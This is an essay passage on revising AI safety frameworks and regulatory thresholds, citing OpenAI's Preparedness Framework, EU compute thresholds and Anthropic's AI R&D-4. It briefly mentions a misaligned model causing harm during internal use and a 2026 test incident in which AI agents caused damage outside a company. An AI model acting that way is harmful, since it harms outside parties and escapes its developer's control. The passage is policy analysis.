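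An old scheme can miss a hazard altogether. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the 2025 revision underspecified and "totally inadequate" but clearly better than the first version, partly because it prominently covered the risk of a misaligned model causing harm while in use inside the company. The 2026 cybersecurity test incident showed that AI agents could cause damage outside a company before any public release. A rule against changing categories would have kept this risk marginal in the framework.

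Outdated categories also use up regulators' time. The EU's compute threshold still covers models from 2023 that are far behind today's leading models, and reviewing them could take staff away from more dangerous ones. Companies may also look for exemptions from rules they consider unreasonable, or delay findings that would trigger those rules. Anthropic said its old policy gave it reason to do this. Claims about these harms, like claims about the harms of gaming, rest mostly on argument rather than measurement.

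Setting a threshold too strictly and setting it too loosely don't always do equal harm. If a threshold for office software is too strict for a year, companies waste money on paperwork, but a threshold for biological weapons that is too loose for the same period could lead to irreversible damage. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for loosening a rule about a severe hazard than for tightening it, even if some outdated duties stay in force in the meantime.

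A developer can reduce the drawbacks of waiting by continuing to report whether models cross an old threshold after it stops requiring safeguards for those that do. Anthropic, for example, could have replaced AI R&D-4 in February 2026 but continued for a year to say whether each new model crossed it. Anthropic would have had to keep making a difficult judgement, and journalists might have treated "crossed" as a broken promise. But outsiders would have learned whether any model met the old threshold and which models the revision had exempted from its requirements.
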